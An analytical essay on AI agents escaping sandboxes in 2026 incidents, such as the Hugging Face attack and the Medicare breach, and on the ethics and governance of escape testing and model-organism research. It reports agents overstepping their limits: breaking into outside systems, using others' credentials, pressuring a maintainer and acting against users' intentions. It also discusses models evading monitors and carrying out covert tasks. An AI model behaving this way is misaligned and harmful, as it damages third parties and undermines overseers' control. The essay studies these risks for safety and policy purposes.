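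Training sandboxes also give a model only narrow preparation for attacking browsers and operating systems. The model's ordinary programming exercises were far more numerous and taught it most of what an attacker needs to know. Rewarding a model for crossing a boundary will clearly make it try more often, but it is less clear whether the reward makes it much better at succeeding.

Anthropic found that Opus 5 circumvents restrictions about as often as Mythos 5 when trying to achieve a user's goal, but is substantially worse at exploiting flaws. This is rough evidence that models can be similarly ready to get round limits yet have quite different levels of skill. The comparison is based on how the models behave in use, though, and doesn't measure how often each broke its sandbox in training.

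The rarity of the behaviour is also puzzling. Internet access would help with many tasks, so if training kept rewarding it, the rate should have climbed well above 0.01%. It may have climbed late in training, since an average over a long run can hide a steep rise at the end. Or the behaviour may have been common early on and become rarer as Anthropic repaired its sandboxes. OpenAI's report is more informative here because it describes how the rate changed during a run.

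Anthropic uses "inoculation prompting" as a backup for problems it hasn't managed to remove. During training, it tells the model that a particular hack is permissible in this exercise, hoping that a model rewarded for the hack will learn something narrow about the exercise and won't come to think of itself as a rule-breaker. Even if this works perfectly, the model still practices the hack, so the method could reduce the readiness to break out without reducing any skill the practice has built.

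The critics are right that "did not explicitly train" is less reassuring than it sounds, but models' general progress in programming still better explains most of the skill. The critics also predict that a model trained in sandboxes without faults would be noticeably worse at attacking software than a copy trained identically but in faulty sandboxes. A developer could test this, starting with a small model.

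### Training meant to help defenders

GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI launched in February 2026, is the clearest case of a developer deliberately training part of this capability for another purpose. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.3-Codex* reports that it was the company's first model "to be directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes it as a coding agent for all kinds of professional work on a computer. OpenAI says it is trying to make the model's cybersecurity skills as available as possible to defenders while hindering attackers.

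Training a model to identify flaws, the skill named in the reported claim, gives it part of what an escape requires. Defenders have to find flaws before they can repair them, so a model that finds flaws quickly is useful to them. An agent in a sandbox could use the same skill to look for flaws in the sandbox. It would still have to turn what it found into a way out, which Mythos Preview couldn't do with the flaw in the virtual machine software.

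The effect of the training is hard to see in the test results. On a set of professional hacking contests, GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit known kinds of flaw in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's tasks, so the difference is about one task.

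The new model was nevertheless the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. The third test has a model carry out every step of an attack on a simulated network, and GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short because it wasn't consistent enough. But general improvement would also make a model more reliable on long tasks, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the special training. The other two tests aren't ideal for measuring that effect either. A model that already scores 87% has little room to improve, and in CVE-Bench the model couldn't read the application's source code, where training in identifying flaws might help most.

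As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning that the model could remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, though it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. There is good evidence that OpenAI sought this capability but poor evidence that it achieved it. With Mythos Preview, by contrast, the skill was obvious and the developer said it hadn't aimed for it.

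Anthropic also expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Carlini and colleagues compare AI to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as some people had feared, but they are now a standard part of how developers protect open-source software. A fuzzer tests the program a person points it at, though, and doesn't switch to the computer it is running on if that program is too difficult. The comparison therefore supports training models to find flaws only as long as somebody controls where those models look.

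A developer could try to train only defensive skills, rewarding a model for finding and repairing flaws but not for exploiting them. Opus 5's results suggest that a model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but the gap may not last. Opus 4.6 had the same imbalance, and Mythos Preview largely closed it within one generation.

### Models made to misbehave

Researchers sometimes give a model a bad trait on purpose, to create what they call a model organism. This can help them study whether a minor fault in training might grow into a serious one. For instance, a model rewarded for cheating on programming exercises might begin to misbehave in situations unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

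Anthropic has tried to produce misaligned models in this way and succeeded. But it found that small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce a model that had consistent bad goals or hid its misbehaviour well. That is modest evidence that such a model is unlikely to arise by accident. This evidence is weaker for Mythos Preview, as Anthropic admits, because the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable.

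The result is also compatible with the behaviour in the 2026 incidents. An agent can persist at an impossible task without having consistent bad goals, and OpenAI's records suggest that ordinary training with some broken tasks can encourage agents to persist by going beyond their set limits.

Fine-tuning means giving a finished model extra training for a narrower purpose. In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer deliberately trains a copy of the model towards something dangerous to find out how much harm a determined person could do with the model. The developer picks a skill, builds tasks that a computer can score, and trains the copy on them until it stops improving. The developer then compares the result with a danger threshold and with what other available models can already do.

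Testing a specially trained copy of a model matters most when a developer plans to let anyone download the model's weights. People who download them can do the same training themselves, and the developer can't take the model back. If the specially trained copy still can't do something dangerous, that is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability than a failure by the ordinary model, which might only have refused or lacked practice. But the strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the training, and someone with more money or a better method might get further.

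Anthropic ran a milder test of this kind on Mythos Preview. It trained a variant to refuse fewer harmful requests and ran it on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can do an ordinary job while secretly carrying out a second task. The variant was no more likely than the normal model to attempt the secret task or to complete it undetected, so the normal model's low score probably wasn't due to reluctance. But the training reduced refusals without teaching the model to act secretly, so the result doesn't show how well Mythos Preview would do if it were trained to do that.

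Anthropic avoided this kind of training partly because the result might be meaningless. A model trained against the monitor meant to catch it, with feedback on its failures, may learn to beat that monitor without getting better at concealment in other settings.

These experiments are the only ones in which a developer set out to produce bad behaviour, and they don't explain the escapes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that any of its escaped agents ran on a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. OpenAI's research model comes closest, because the company had trained it to be unusually persistent and cooperative. OpenAI wanted those traits because they were useful, and would have welcomed them in a product.

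## Is it right to produce or draw out a dangerous capability in order to study it?

A researcher who trains a model to misbehave, or helps one escape a sandbox, creates some danger to learn about a greater one. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what would happen if nobody did the research, and on whether anybody acts on the findings.

### Why test for something you hope isn't there?

When ARC Evals published its report on the twelve replication tasks in 2023, it explained in *Managing risks of our own work* that it wanted to improve both people's understanding of dangerous capabilities and the methods for testing them, so that society could recognise a dangerous model before it was able to cause a catastrophe. If a developer knows its next model can get through a certain kind of barrier, it can build a better barrier first. Otherwise, it may learn of the problem only when the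 model reaches someone else's server and the owner reports it.

Results from biology tests have influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The article reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while recent models scored 55% to 61% without human help. The danger may be smaller than the scores suggest. In a trial published in February 2026, 153 people with little experience of biology attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Four of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with five of those who had only the internet. Adding safeguards was still reasonable, because the developers had to decide before anyone knew the trial's results.

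METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, which dates from when METR was called ARC Evals, also says the team should impose risks only when they are small compared with those developers impose and bring benefits in proportion. A developer that releases a model may be giving it to millions of people. A few supervised test runs add little danger by comparison, and they may be the last chance to find out what the model can do before those people have it.

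This comparison is more convincing from an outside tester than from a developer. An outside tester usually can't stop a release, so it can reasonably assume the release will happen. A developer that tests its own model decides whether to release it, so it can't cite its own release plans as the reason the test is comparatively safe.

### A fault to practise on

Another reason to produce a dangerous capability is to test defences against it. When Hubinger and colleagues (2023) wrote *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, many researchers worried that a model might behave well in training and pursue a different goal once it was in use, but nobody had a good example to study. Without one, they couldn't tell whether a method for detecting such a model would work. Hubinger and colleagues proposed building models that deceive people and testing each defence on them. If ordinary safety training removed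 the deception every time, that would suggest the problem was unlikely to arise in practice. They didn't expect this result and said they already had some preliminary evidence against it.

They thought the research would be useful whether or not it uncovered a problem. If deceptive models proved very hard to make, people could worry less about them. If they were easy to make, the examples might persuade companies and governments to accept costly precautions, much as scientific agreement about the ozone layer helped bring about the Montreal Protocol. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the work to studying a disease in mice, and adds that deliberately faulty models could be used to test developers' arguments that an advanced system is safe.

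Experiments can also reveal problems that nobody thought to worry about. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a narrow fault spreads into general misbehaviour. Turner, Soligo and colleagues note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published considered it highly unexpected.

Hubinger and colleagues accepted that they were proposing to build models more dangerous than would otherwise exist. As precautions, they suggested that researchers only fine-tune existing models, which was unlikely to add much capability, and not release the results publicly. They also suggested starting early and using the smallest models that could show the fault.

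The 2023 argument relied partly on models being weak at the time, when even the best failed ARC Evals' replication tests. The most capable models are no longer that weak, and some have since broken into real companies. Hubinger and colleagues did say that people should reconsider the risks as the work progressed. Using small models, as they advised, is now the most valuable of the precautions, because it still works however capable the largest models become.

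### How the research can do harm

Shevlane and colleagues warned in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that a badly managed test of replication could end in real replication. Nobody has reported that happening, but a test of hacking skills that OpenAI ran in July 2026 led to real hacking. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported the following month that developers and security companies were reconsidering how they ran such tests, after models from at least three firms had escaped. OpenAI has since said, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *What Also Happened*, that it notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity. The statement covers misaligned activity in general, so tests may account for only part of it.

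Supervision reduces the risk of an accident, but how well it works can depend on how capable the model is, which is what the testers are trying to find out. In 2023, ARC Evals had people supervise every run and approve each action an agent took while browsing the web. It admitted that a sufficiently aware agent might disguise what it was doing, but its results strongly suggested that these agents weren't good enough to do so. This approach is sensible if models improve gradually, because testers can use each result to judge how careful to be with the next model. It is less safe when one model is much more capable than the last, as Mythos Preview was.

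Even a test that causes no accident can spread dangerous knowledge. Shevlane and colleagues point out that others can train models on a dataset made for testing, or copy the methods testers used to draw out a capability. The creator of Auto-GPT, an early program that turned a language model into an agent, said a description of ARC Evals' tests had inspired him. ARC Evals thinks somebody would soon have built something similar without it, because the developers of LangChain, another agent toolkit, had started independently.

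ARC Evals left complete transcripts and detailed accounts of its agents' strengths and weaknesses out of its 2023 report. Its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk, but it was cautious because some reviewers had serious concerns. It cited *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, an essay in which Paul Christiano argues that sharing such information significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it also attracts investment.

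Testers can sometimes publish a test while withholding the dangerous parts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge whose creators removed sensitive material before releasing it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says competitors could usefully share some research on assessing dangerous capabilities, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous ones could be too sensitive to share. But if outsiders can't read the transcripts, they can't check whether the testers led the model to its answer. ARC Evals offered other safety researchers private access on request, which is a reasonable compromise.

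Test results can be dangerous information too. Shevlane and colleagues repeat the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. They also worry that a company that learns a competitor is ahead may spend less time on safety to catch up. Sceptics quoted in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava (*Zuckerberg nemet mondott az AI-fékre, de egyre többen tartanak a végső katasztrófától*) suspect that alarming talk about AI also raises the companies' prestige and market value. That is a good reason to be wary when a developer describes how powerful its model is, though it doesn't justify dismissing a break-in that the victim discovered first.

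A frightening demonstration can also mislead people if the researchers did much of the work themselves. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* says the episode drew more attention than the team had expected, although people had been helping the agent when it got stuck. Hubinger and colleagues call such help "spoonfeeding" and want researchers to reduce it step by step, until the fault appears in normal training or even in training designed to prevent it. A heavily assisted model can still show whether a detector works, so a commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* was too strict in thinking that experiments with any spoonfeeding weren't very informative. But such a model is weak evidence of how often the fault would arise by itself, and researchers who present it as a forecast mislead their audience.

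Finally, the research may not change anything. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful output from a model, for stopping as soon as they succeed. They rarely measure what the same people could have done with an ordinary web search, so it isn't clear what a developer should do about the result. Developers can also ignore clear results. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally.

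A safety test can make things worse by giving false reassurance. If developers train a model to pass a particular test, it may pass without being any safer. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars were built to pass emissions tests without being clean on the road.

### The influenza experiments

Virologists had a similar argument over gain-of-function research. Around 2011, two teams were studying whether H5N1 bird flu could evolve to spread easily between people. The virus rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center each created a strain that spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Fouchier called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can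 make".

*Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016) describes what followed. An American advisory board first recommended publishing the papers without the details of the methods, but later approved publishing revised versions in full, and both appeared in 2012. Influenza researchers voluntarily suspended this kind of work from January 2012 to February 2013. In 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the United States paused funding for such experiments on influenza and two other kinds of virus. It lifted the pause in 2017.

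People still disagree about what the experiments achieved. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, who says that researchers now check new H5N1 viruses for changes in the protein where the important mutations occurred, and give viruses with those changes priority for vaccine development. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replies that viruses in nature may evolve differently from those in a laboratory, and that the experiments produced no new information useful for developing countermeasures. Michael Imperiale, another virologist, suggests simply stockpiling H5N1 vaccines.

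Sutton's example is a real benefit, because it changed what researchers do when a new virus appears. But more than a decade later, nobody can show that the experiments prevented an outbreak, and less dangerous research might have produced some of the same knowledge. The size of the risk is just as hard to determine, because nobody knows whether either strain would have spread between people. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died.

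Selgelid wrote his analysis for the US government while it was deciding what to fund. He proposed judging each study by eight principles:

- how important the research question is
- whether the benefits are likely to outweigh the risks
- whether the researchers have minimised the risks, including by considering safer studies
- how manageable the remaining risks are
- whether the benefits and burdens fall fairly
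- whether decisions reflect the values of the public
- how good the evidence behind the decision is
- whether other countries have had a say

A study does better or worse on each of these rather than passing or failing, and the more dangerous it is, the better it needs to do. Selgelid avoided strict thresholds because nobody can say exactly how risky a study must be to count as extraordinarily risky, or how important its question must then be.

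### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "gain-of-function research" for intentionally training an AI system to be harmful in order to study the risk. It warns that researchers might uncover capabilities far worse than they expected, and suggests that such work may be prudent only with strict safety procedures, oversight and responsible sharing of information. Shevlane and colleagues think the comparison to gain-of-function research fits much better when a researcher invents a new way to make a model dangerous than when they fine-tune one by standard methods, especially if the resulting model is highly capable and general.

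Most tests of escape measure a capability the model already has, so they don't fit even the broader description. The closest equivalent in virology is testing whether a natural virus spreads between ferrets. Sutton did this with H7N9, another bird flu, and found that it sometimes infected animals in neighbouring cages. He proposed a gain-of-function experiment only after this, to see whether adding the mutations he had found would make the virus more contagious.

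But the virus had picked up those mutations while it was spreading between his ferrets, so even measuring a capability can change it. Something similar happens when testers keep training a model until it succeeds.

A dangerous model is easier to get rid of than an escaped virus, provided nobody has copied it. As far as anyone has reported, the agents that escaped in 2026 didn't take their weights with them, so the developers could stop them by shutting down their own systems. A laboratory can't stop an infection that way. But if somebody steals the weights, every copy works as well as the original, and the developer can't recall any of them. Deleting a model also doesn't stop people from using a published method to make another.

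The biggest difference from influenza research is that AI capabilities keep growing even if nobody studies the dangerous ones. Companies compete to sell models that are better at programming and less likely to give up, and there is no similar competition to make influenza more contagious. The training that made GPT-4 more helpful may also have made it better at ARC Evals' replication tasks. Banning tests would leave people knowing less about this growth without stopping it.

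The comparison with virology is a stronger argument for scrutinising commercial training than for restricting tests. In a forum discussion, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, one participant argues that all technological development is gain-of-function research on matter, and that what matters is how dangerous the new function is. By that standard, training GPT-5.3-Codex to find software flaws deserves at least as much scrutiny as asking it to leave a sandbox.

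Many virologists resent the comparison. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) retells the AI companies' incidents as a series of leaks from virus laboratories and imagines how the public would react. She points out that virologists must follow rules at several levels of government, and complains that AI companies are left to regulate themselves.

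### Asking a model to leave its sandbox

Suppose a developer wants to run a new coding agent on its own servers, but first plans to tell the agent to escape its sandbox and report how it did so. Selgelid's first four principles give a fairly clear idea of when this would be right.

Whether an agent can get out of a particular sandbox is an important question if the developer is about to rely on that sandbox. It matters less if the agent is plainly weaker than one that failed the same test last month, or if the developer only wants a striking story for its launch. The question is also better than "Can AI escape?", because engineers can use the answer to work out what to repair.

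The developer can learn most of what it needs to know in safer ways. It could put the sandbox inside a second, isolated network and let the agent reach a decoy internet. It could also hire a human security expert to attack the sandbox first, so that the agent doesn't get out through an obvious mistake. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends substitute tasks when a direct test, such as asking an AI system to develop a bioweapon, would be dangerous. Success on suitable substitutes is good evidence that the system has the capability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

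Selgelid doesn't require researchers to choose a safer study that would answer the question less well. A decoy could be less informative if the agent recognises it and behaves differently. This is a serious problem when testers want to know what an agent tends to do, but a smaller one when they have asked it to escape and only want to know whether it can. The requested Mythos Preview escape does poorly on this principle because the real internet, not a decoy, was beyond the barrier.

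A simple calculation helps with the balance of benefit and risk. Let p be the chance that the agent will cause a serious incident if the developer goes ahead as planned. Let d be the chance that the test reveals the problem, and a the chance that the developer then acts on the result and prevents the incident. If the test itself has a chance r of causing an equally serious incident, it does more good than harm when

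r < p × d × a.

Suppose p is 2%, d is 50% and a is 40%. The test is then worthwhile if its chance of causing an incident is less than 0.4%, or one in 250. If the developer is under so much pressure to launch that a is only 5%, the limit falls to one in 2,000. If nothing the test finds could change the developer's plans, the test isn't worth any risk. A developer can therefore make a test easier to justify by deciding in advance what it will do if the agent gets out.

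These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. The formula also leaves out the damage from publishing a dangerous method, the false reassurance when a dangerous agent fails to get out, and whether the people at risk are the ones who benefit. But it shows why the complaint that test results change nothing is so serious, since a low value of *a* can make an otherwise worthwhile test reckless.

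Whether the remaining risk is manageable depends on how quickly somebody would notice a real escape and whether they could stop it. The risk is manageable when a person is watching a single agent, but not when hundreds of agents run with nobody watching each one. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out. The developer also needs a way to shut the agent down that the agent can't reach, and should keep the model's weights somewhere else. Selgelid allows that a sufficiently important study might justify risks that nobody can manage. That exception is hard to apply to a sandbox test, because a developer can nearly always make the test smaller.

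The test is easy to justify if the developer uses a decoy, supervises the agent and has agreed to repair any weakness it finds. It may even be wrong not to run the test, because an agent could otherwise find the same weakness when nobody is watching.

### How the verdict depends on "deliberate"

This test draws out an existing capability, which is the easiest of the five kinds of deliberate action to defend. The others raise questions about intention. Selgelid discusses the doctrine of double effect, under which an action with a foreseen bad effect can be permissible if the action isn't wrong in itself, the person doesn't intend the bad effect or use it to achieve the good one, and the good outweighs the bad. Critics object that it is often hard to distinguish what someone intends from what they merely foresee. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, whose analysis Selgelid follows, holds that scientists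 are responsible for harms they both foresee and enable, and therefore have a duty to minimise the risks.

When the capability is a by-product of general improvement, no research question justifies it, so the justification has to come from the model's uses. Developers of increasingly capable models should now expect the capability even when they don't aim for it. If they do expect it, Uniacke's duty applies, and testing the sandbox is part of fulfilling it. It would be strange to accept the training that made the test necessary but object to the test as too dangerous.

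When training accidentally rewards an AI for crossing boundaries, the main question is whether the developer took enough care. Nobody can prevent every fault in thousands of training tasks, and a developer that finds and repairs one promptly has done little wrong. That excuse weakens the longer the fault continues after a warning. OpenAI had a much better excuse in early May 2026, when an agent first probed the company's software service, than after one of its own teams had seen agents going online without permission.

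Training a model for defence deliberately produces a dangerous capability, but the benefits are more tangible than those of the influenza experiments. When a model finds a software flaw and somebody fixes it, attackers can no longer use that flaw on systems that have the fix. Knowing which mutations make a virus more contagious doesn't protect anyone until somebody develops a vaccine or acts on a warning. The case for defensive training is therefore strong where fixes are quick and the developer controls who can use the model, and weaker where old software goes unfixed for years.

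Installing a dangerous trait for study is the closest to gain-of-function research. The researchers don't intend the trait to harm anyone, but they can't call it a side effect, because the study depends on it. The danger depends on the trait and the model. Most model organisms acquire a bad inclination rather than a new skill, so a small model trained to attempt escape is unlikely to get far. If a model already escapes easily when asked, adding the inclination could be enough to make it escape without being asked. Doing so would be hard to justify unless the question couldn't be answered using smaller models, and would require much stronger containment than Hubinger and colleagues had in mind in 2023.

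## Who bears the risk of such tests, and who may allow them?

A developer that weighs a test's risks against its benefits is partly weighing risks to other people. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's cybersecurity test, yet its security team spent two weeks on the aftermath. No one asked for consent from the owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's package, the people whose login details agents used, or an open-source maintainer whom an agent pressured. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* mentions compromised credentials on four more platforms.

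### What consent would have required

In research on people, the researcher normally explains the risks to each participant beforehand, and participants can refuse or leave at any time. A committee that includes people from outside the institution must approve the plan first, and researchers must promptly report unexpected harm to the committee. If a study carries more than minimal risk, American rules also require researchers to tell participants whether they would get treatment or compensation for an injury, though the rules don't guarantee compensation. ARC Evals' 2023 email test came close to this standard, since the student whose login the agent tried to steal had agreed to take part.

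Companies that hire people to attack their computers get a similar result by contract. The owner authorises the attack in writing, lists the machines in scope, and agrees with the testers on dates, an emergency contact and what to do with any data they find. Testers who stray onto another machine are expected to stop and tell someone. The contract can also settle who pays for damage.

Anthropic's tests used invented targets, so there was no owner to ask for permission, and Anthropic set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic could authorise attacks on its own practice machines, but not on a real business that happened to share a name with the invented target.

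An escaped agent might reach almost anyone with a computer online, so no developer could have gotten consent from everyone at risk. People who live near a virus laboratory are in much the same position. Nobody asks each of them before an experiment, so they depend on the laboratory's containment, on someone outside the research team checking the plan, and on a quick warning if anything gets out.

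### Finding out late

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, identified its first three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. That was fairly quick, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April, and none of the organisations had reported a problem. Anthropic was still trying to contact one of them when it published its account on 30 July.

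OpenAI was much slower to notify Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from documents the government released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't email the agency until 10 September, 29 days later. It reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

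OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his explanation that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. But Services Australia needed very few facts to act. The agent had got in through a flaw that required no password, and anyone else could have used it until someone fixed it or took the portal offline. Australia's home affairs minister says attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By that measure, waiting 29 days was reckless, even though the agent had gone.

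The warning then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI had sent it to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September, after confirming the flaw. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. An organisation may want to know about a breach immediately but prefer that nobody else does, so a duty to notify it doesn't ensure that the public finds out.

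By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't written to the agency. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company now promises to notify people immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The review costs more than $500,000 a day. A legal duty to report known incidents would achieve much less without a duty to look for them, because a company that never searches its records has little to report.

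### Who pays?

Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's programme that gives defenders access to its cybersecurity models, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That may be useful, but the security team still lost two weeks.

Compensation also affects how carefully a developer prepares the next test. Suppose an independent check of a test network costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of a breach by one percentage point. If a breach would cost outsiders $10 million, the check prevents $100,000 of expected harm, twice its cost. A developer that expected to pay for all of the harm would do the check. But if it expects to pay for only a fifth, the check saves it just $20,000, so it has a financial reason to skip it.

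When victims don't know what happened to them, a strict compensation rule could discourage companies from searching their old records, as Anthropic did. A company that searches may find evidence against itself, but it may never hear from anybody if it doesn't. The law could counter this by also requiring companies to search or by treating those that come forward more leniently.

### Who decides today

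The developer decides whether to run a test, which safeguards to switch off and when to stop. Sometimes it shares the work with a contractor, which can leave a gap in responsibility. For example, neither Anthropic nor its contractor Irregular noticed that their test machines were connected to the internet. In June, on-call staff at OpenAI advised letting a run continue after agents had taken control of a shared service.

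Government institutes also run tests, but they can't insist on access. In Britain, developers deal with the UK AI Security Institute voluntarily, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. British regulators can't examine AI systems before release or block a release they consider too dangerous. The institute can advise a developer that a test is unsafe but has no statutory power to stop it.

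Biologists have less freedom. An American university that takes federal health research money for work with engineered DNA must have a biosafety committee with at least two members from outside the institution. The committee must approve the riskier experiments before they start. Starting in 2017, U.S. health officials separately reviewed projects likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen before the government decided whether to fund them.

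A committee like those used in biosafety would suit AI testing better than funding review, because it can examine an experiment no matter who pays for it. Refusing a grant doesn't stop a company that funds its own tests. The committee would need the power to stop a test, and some members whose pay didn't depend on the next model. Its main weakness is that the institution it oversees appoints it. A developer could fill the committee with sympathetic outsiders, or give it so little information that it approved everything.

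### What the developers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records, and has since resumed external ones. It promised more continuous monitoring of its tests and closer checks on the contractors who build them. OpenAI has paused training twice since the July attack, the second time after an agent got online in September. These pauses were meaningful because they delayed the companies' work, but each company chose when to stop and what would be safe enough to restart.

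OpenAI has also proposed preparing a safety case before a training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It would cover the training stage, which tests of finished models miss and during which some agents have reached outside systems. Even a safety case used only inside the company could be useful. Before restarting the ExploitGym tests on 7 July, for example, OpenAI would have had to explain why it was safe to rely on a service that agents had been misusing since May. But if the people who want the run also judge the argument, they will be tempted to accept a weak one.

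METR wants independent researchers to lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst incidents. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from several developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests conducting a narrower inquiry first and publishing the basic facts from it.

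The first outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack fell well short of this, because its investigators had to accept limits on what they could examine and publish. Critics add that OpenAI supplied the computing services for the inquiry, worth roughly $400,000 at its public prices, and can decide whether to invite the same people back. Calling the report a whitewash would be unfair, since it contained many findings that embarrassed the company, including evidence that agents knew the attack was wrong. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI chose the questions, because investigators who may not ask how a behaviour arose can't say whether the company has fixed it.

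Aviation has a better arrangement. When an airliner crashes in the United States, a federal board investigates without an invitation from the airline and decides for itself what to publish. A similar body for AI would need technical staff who could earn far more at the companies they investigate, but it could continue its work without those companies' permission.

### What the law covers

At the end of September 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was preparing to formally demand information from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the inquiry concerns unfair and deceptive practices, and that the agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the July attack. Mediafax's *SUA deschid o investigație majoră asupra OpenAI și Anthropic*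 reports that METR is also under examination.

The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that developers may be liable when agents in their security tests cause attacks. He treats an agent as a tool that does what it is told. This doesn't describe the July attack well, since nobody told the agents to enter Hugging Face, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. A company chose to run the agents without their usual safeguards, and it can be responsible for the result whether or not they obeyed. However, the commission can pursue developers only after a test has gone wrong, and it doesn't approve tests in advance.

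Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents. Companies would have 15 days to report such an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 26 November the bill was still with a House committee.

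The sponsors' draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is sensible because testers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose, and a department that received a report each time a model misbehaved in a simulation would soon ignore the reports. But Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that another incident like the one at Hugging Face apparently wouldn't trigger the emergency power. The draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so its sponsors may not have had such a case in mind.

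A government lawyer could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents on Hugging Face's servers had left theirs. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer could easily reply that the exemption applies under that term. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, while most of the agents involved in July ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. Congress could fix the first problem by exempting only incidents whose effects stay on the tester's own machines, and the second by covering unreleased models.

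Even then, the victim might not find out, because the bill would not require anyone to tell the owner of a computer that an agent has broken into it. Companies would send their reports to the department, and the bill would exempt any non-public information in them from freedom of information requests.

A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), has a narrower exemption for evaluations. It exempts a model deceiving its developer when the evaluation was designed to elicit that behaviour, but it counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident whether or not it happens during a test. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new requirements for outside audits and incident reporting. Illinois already has an audit law for AI developers, and the bill would make it harder for other states to pass similar laws. One of the bill's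 sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stronger rules.

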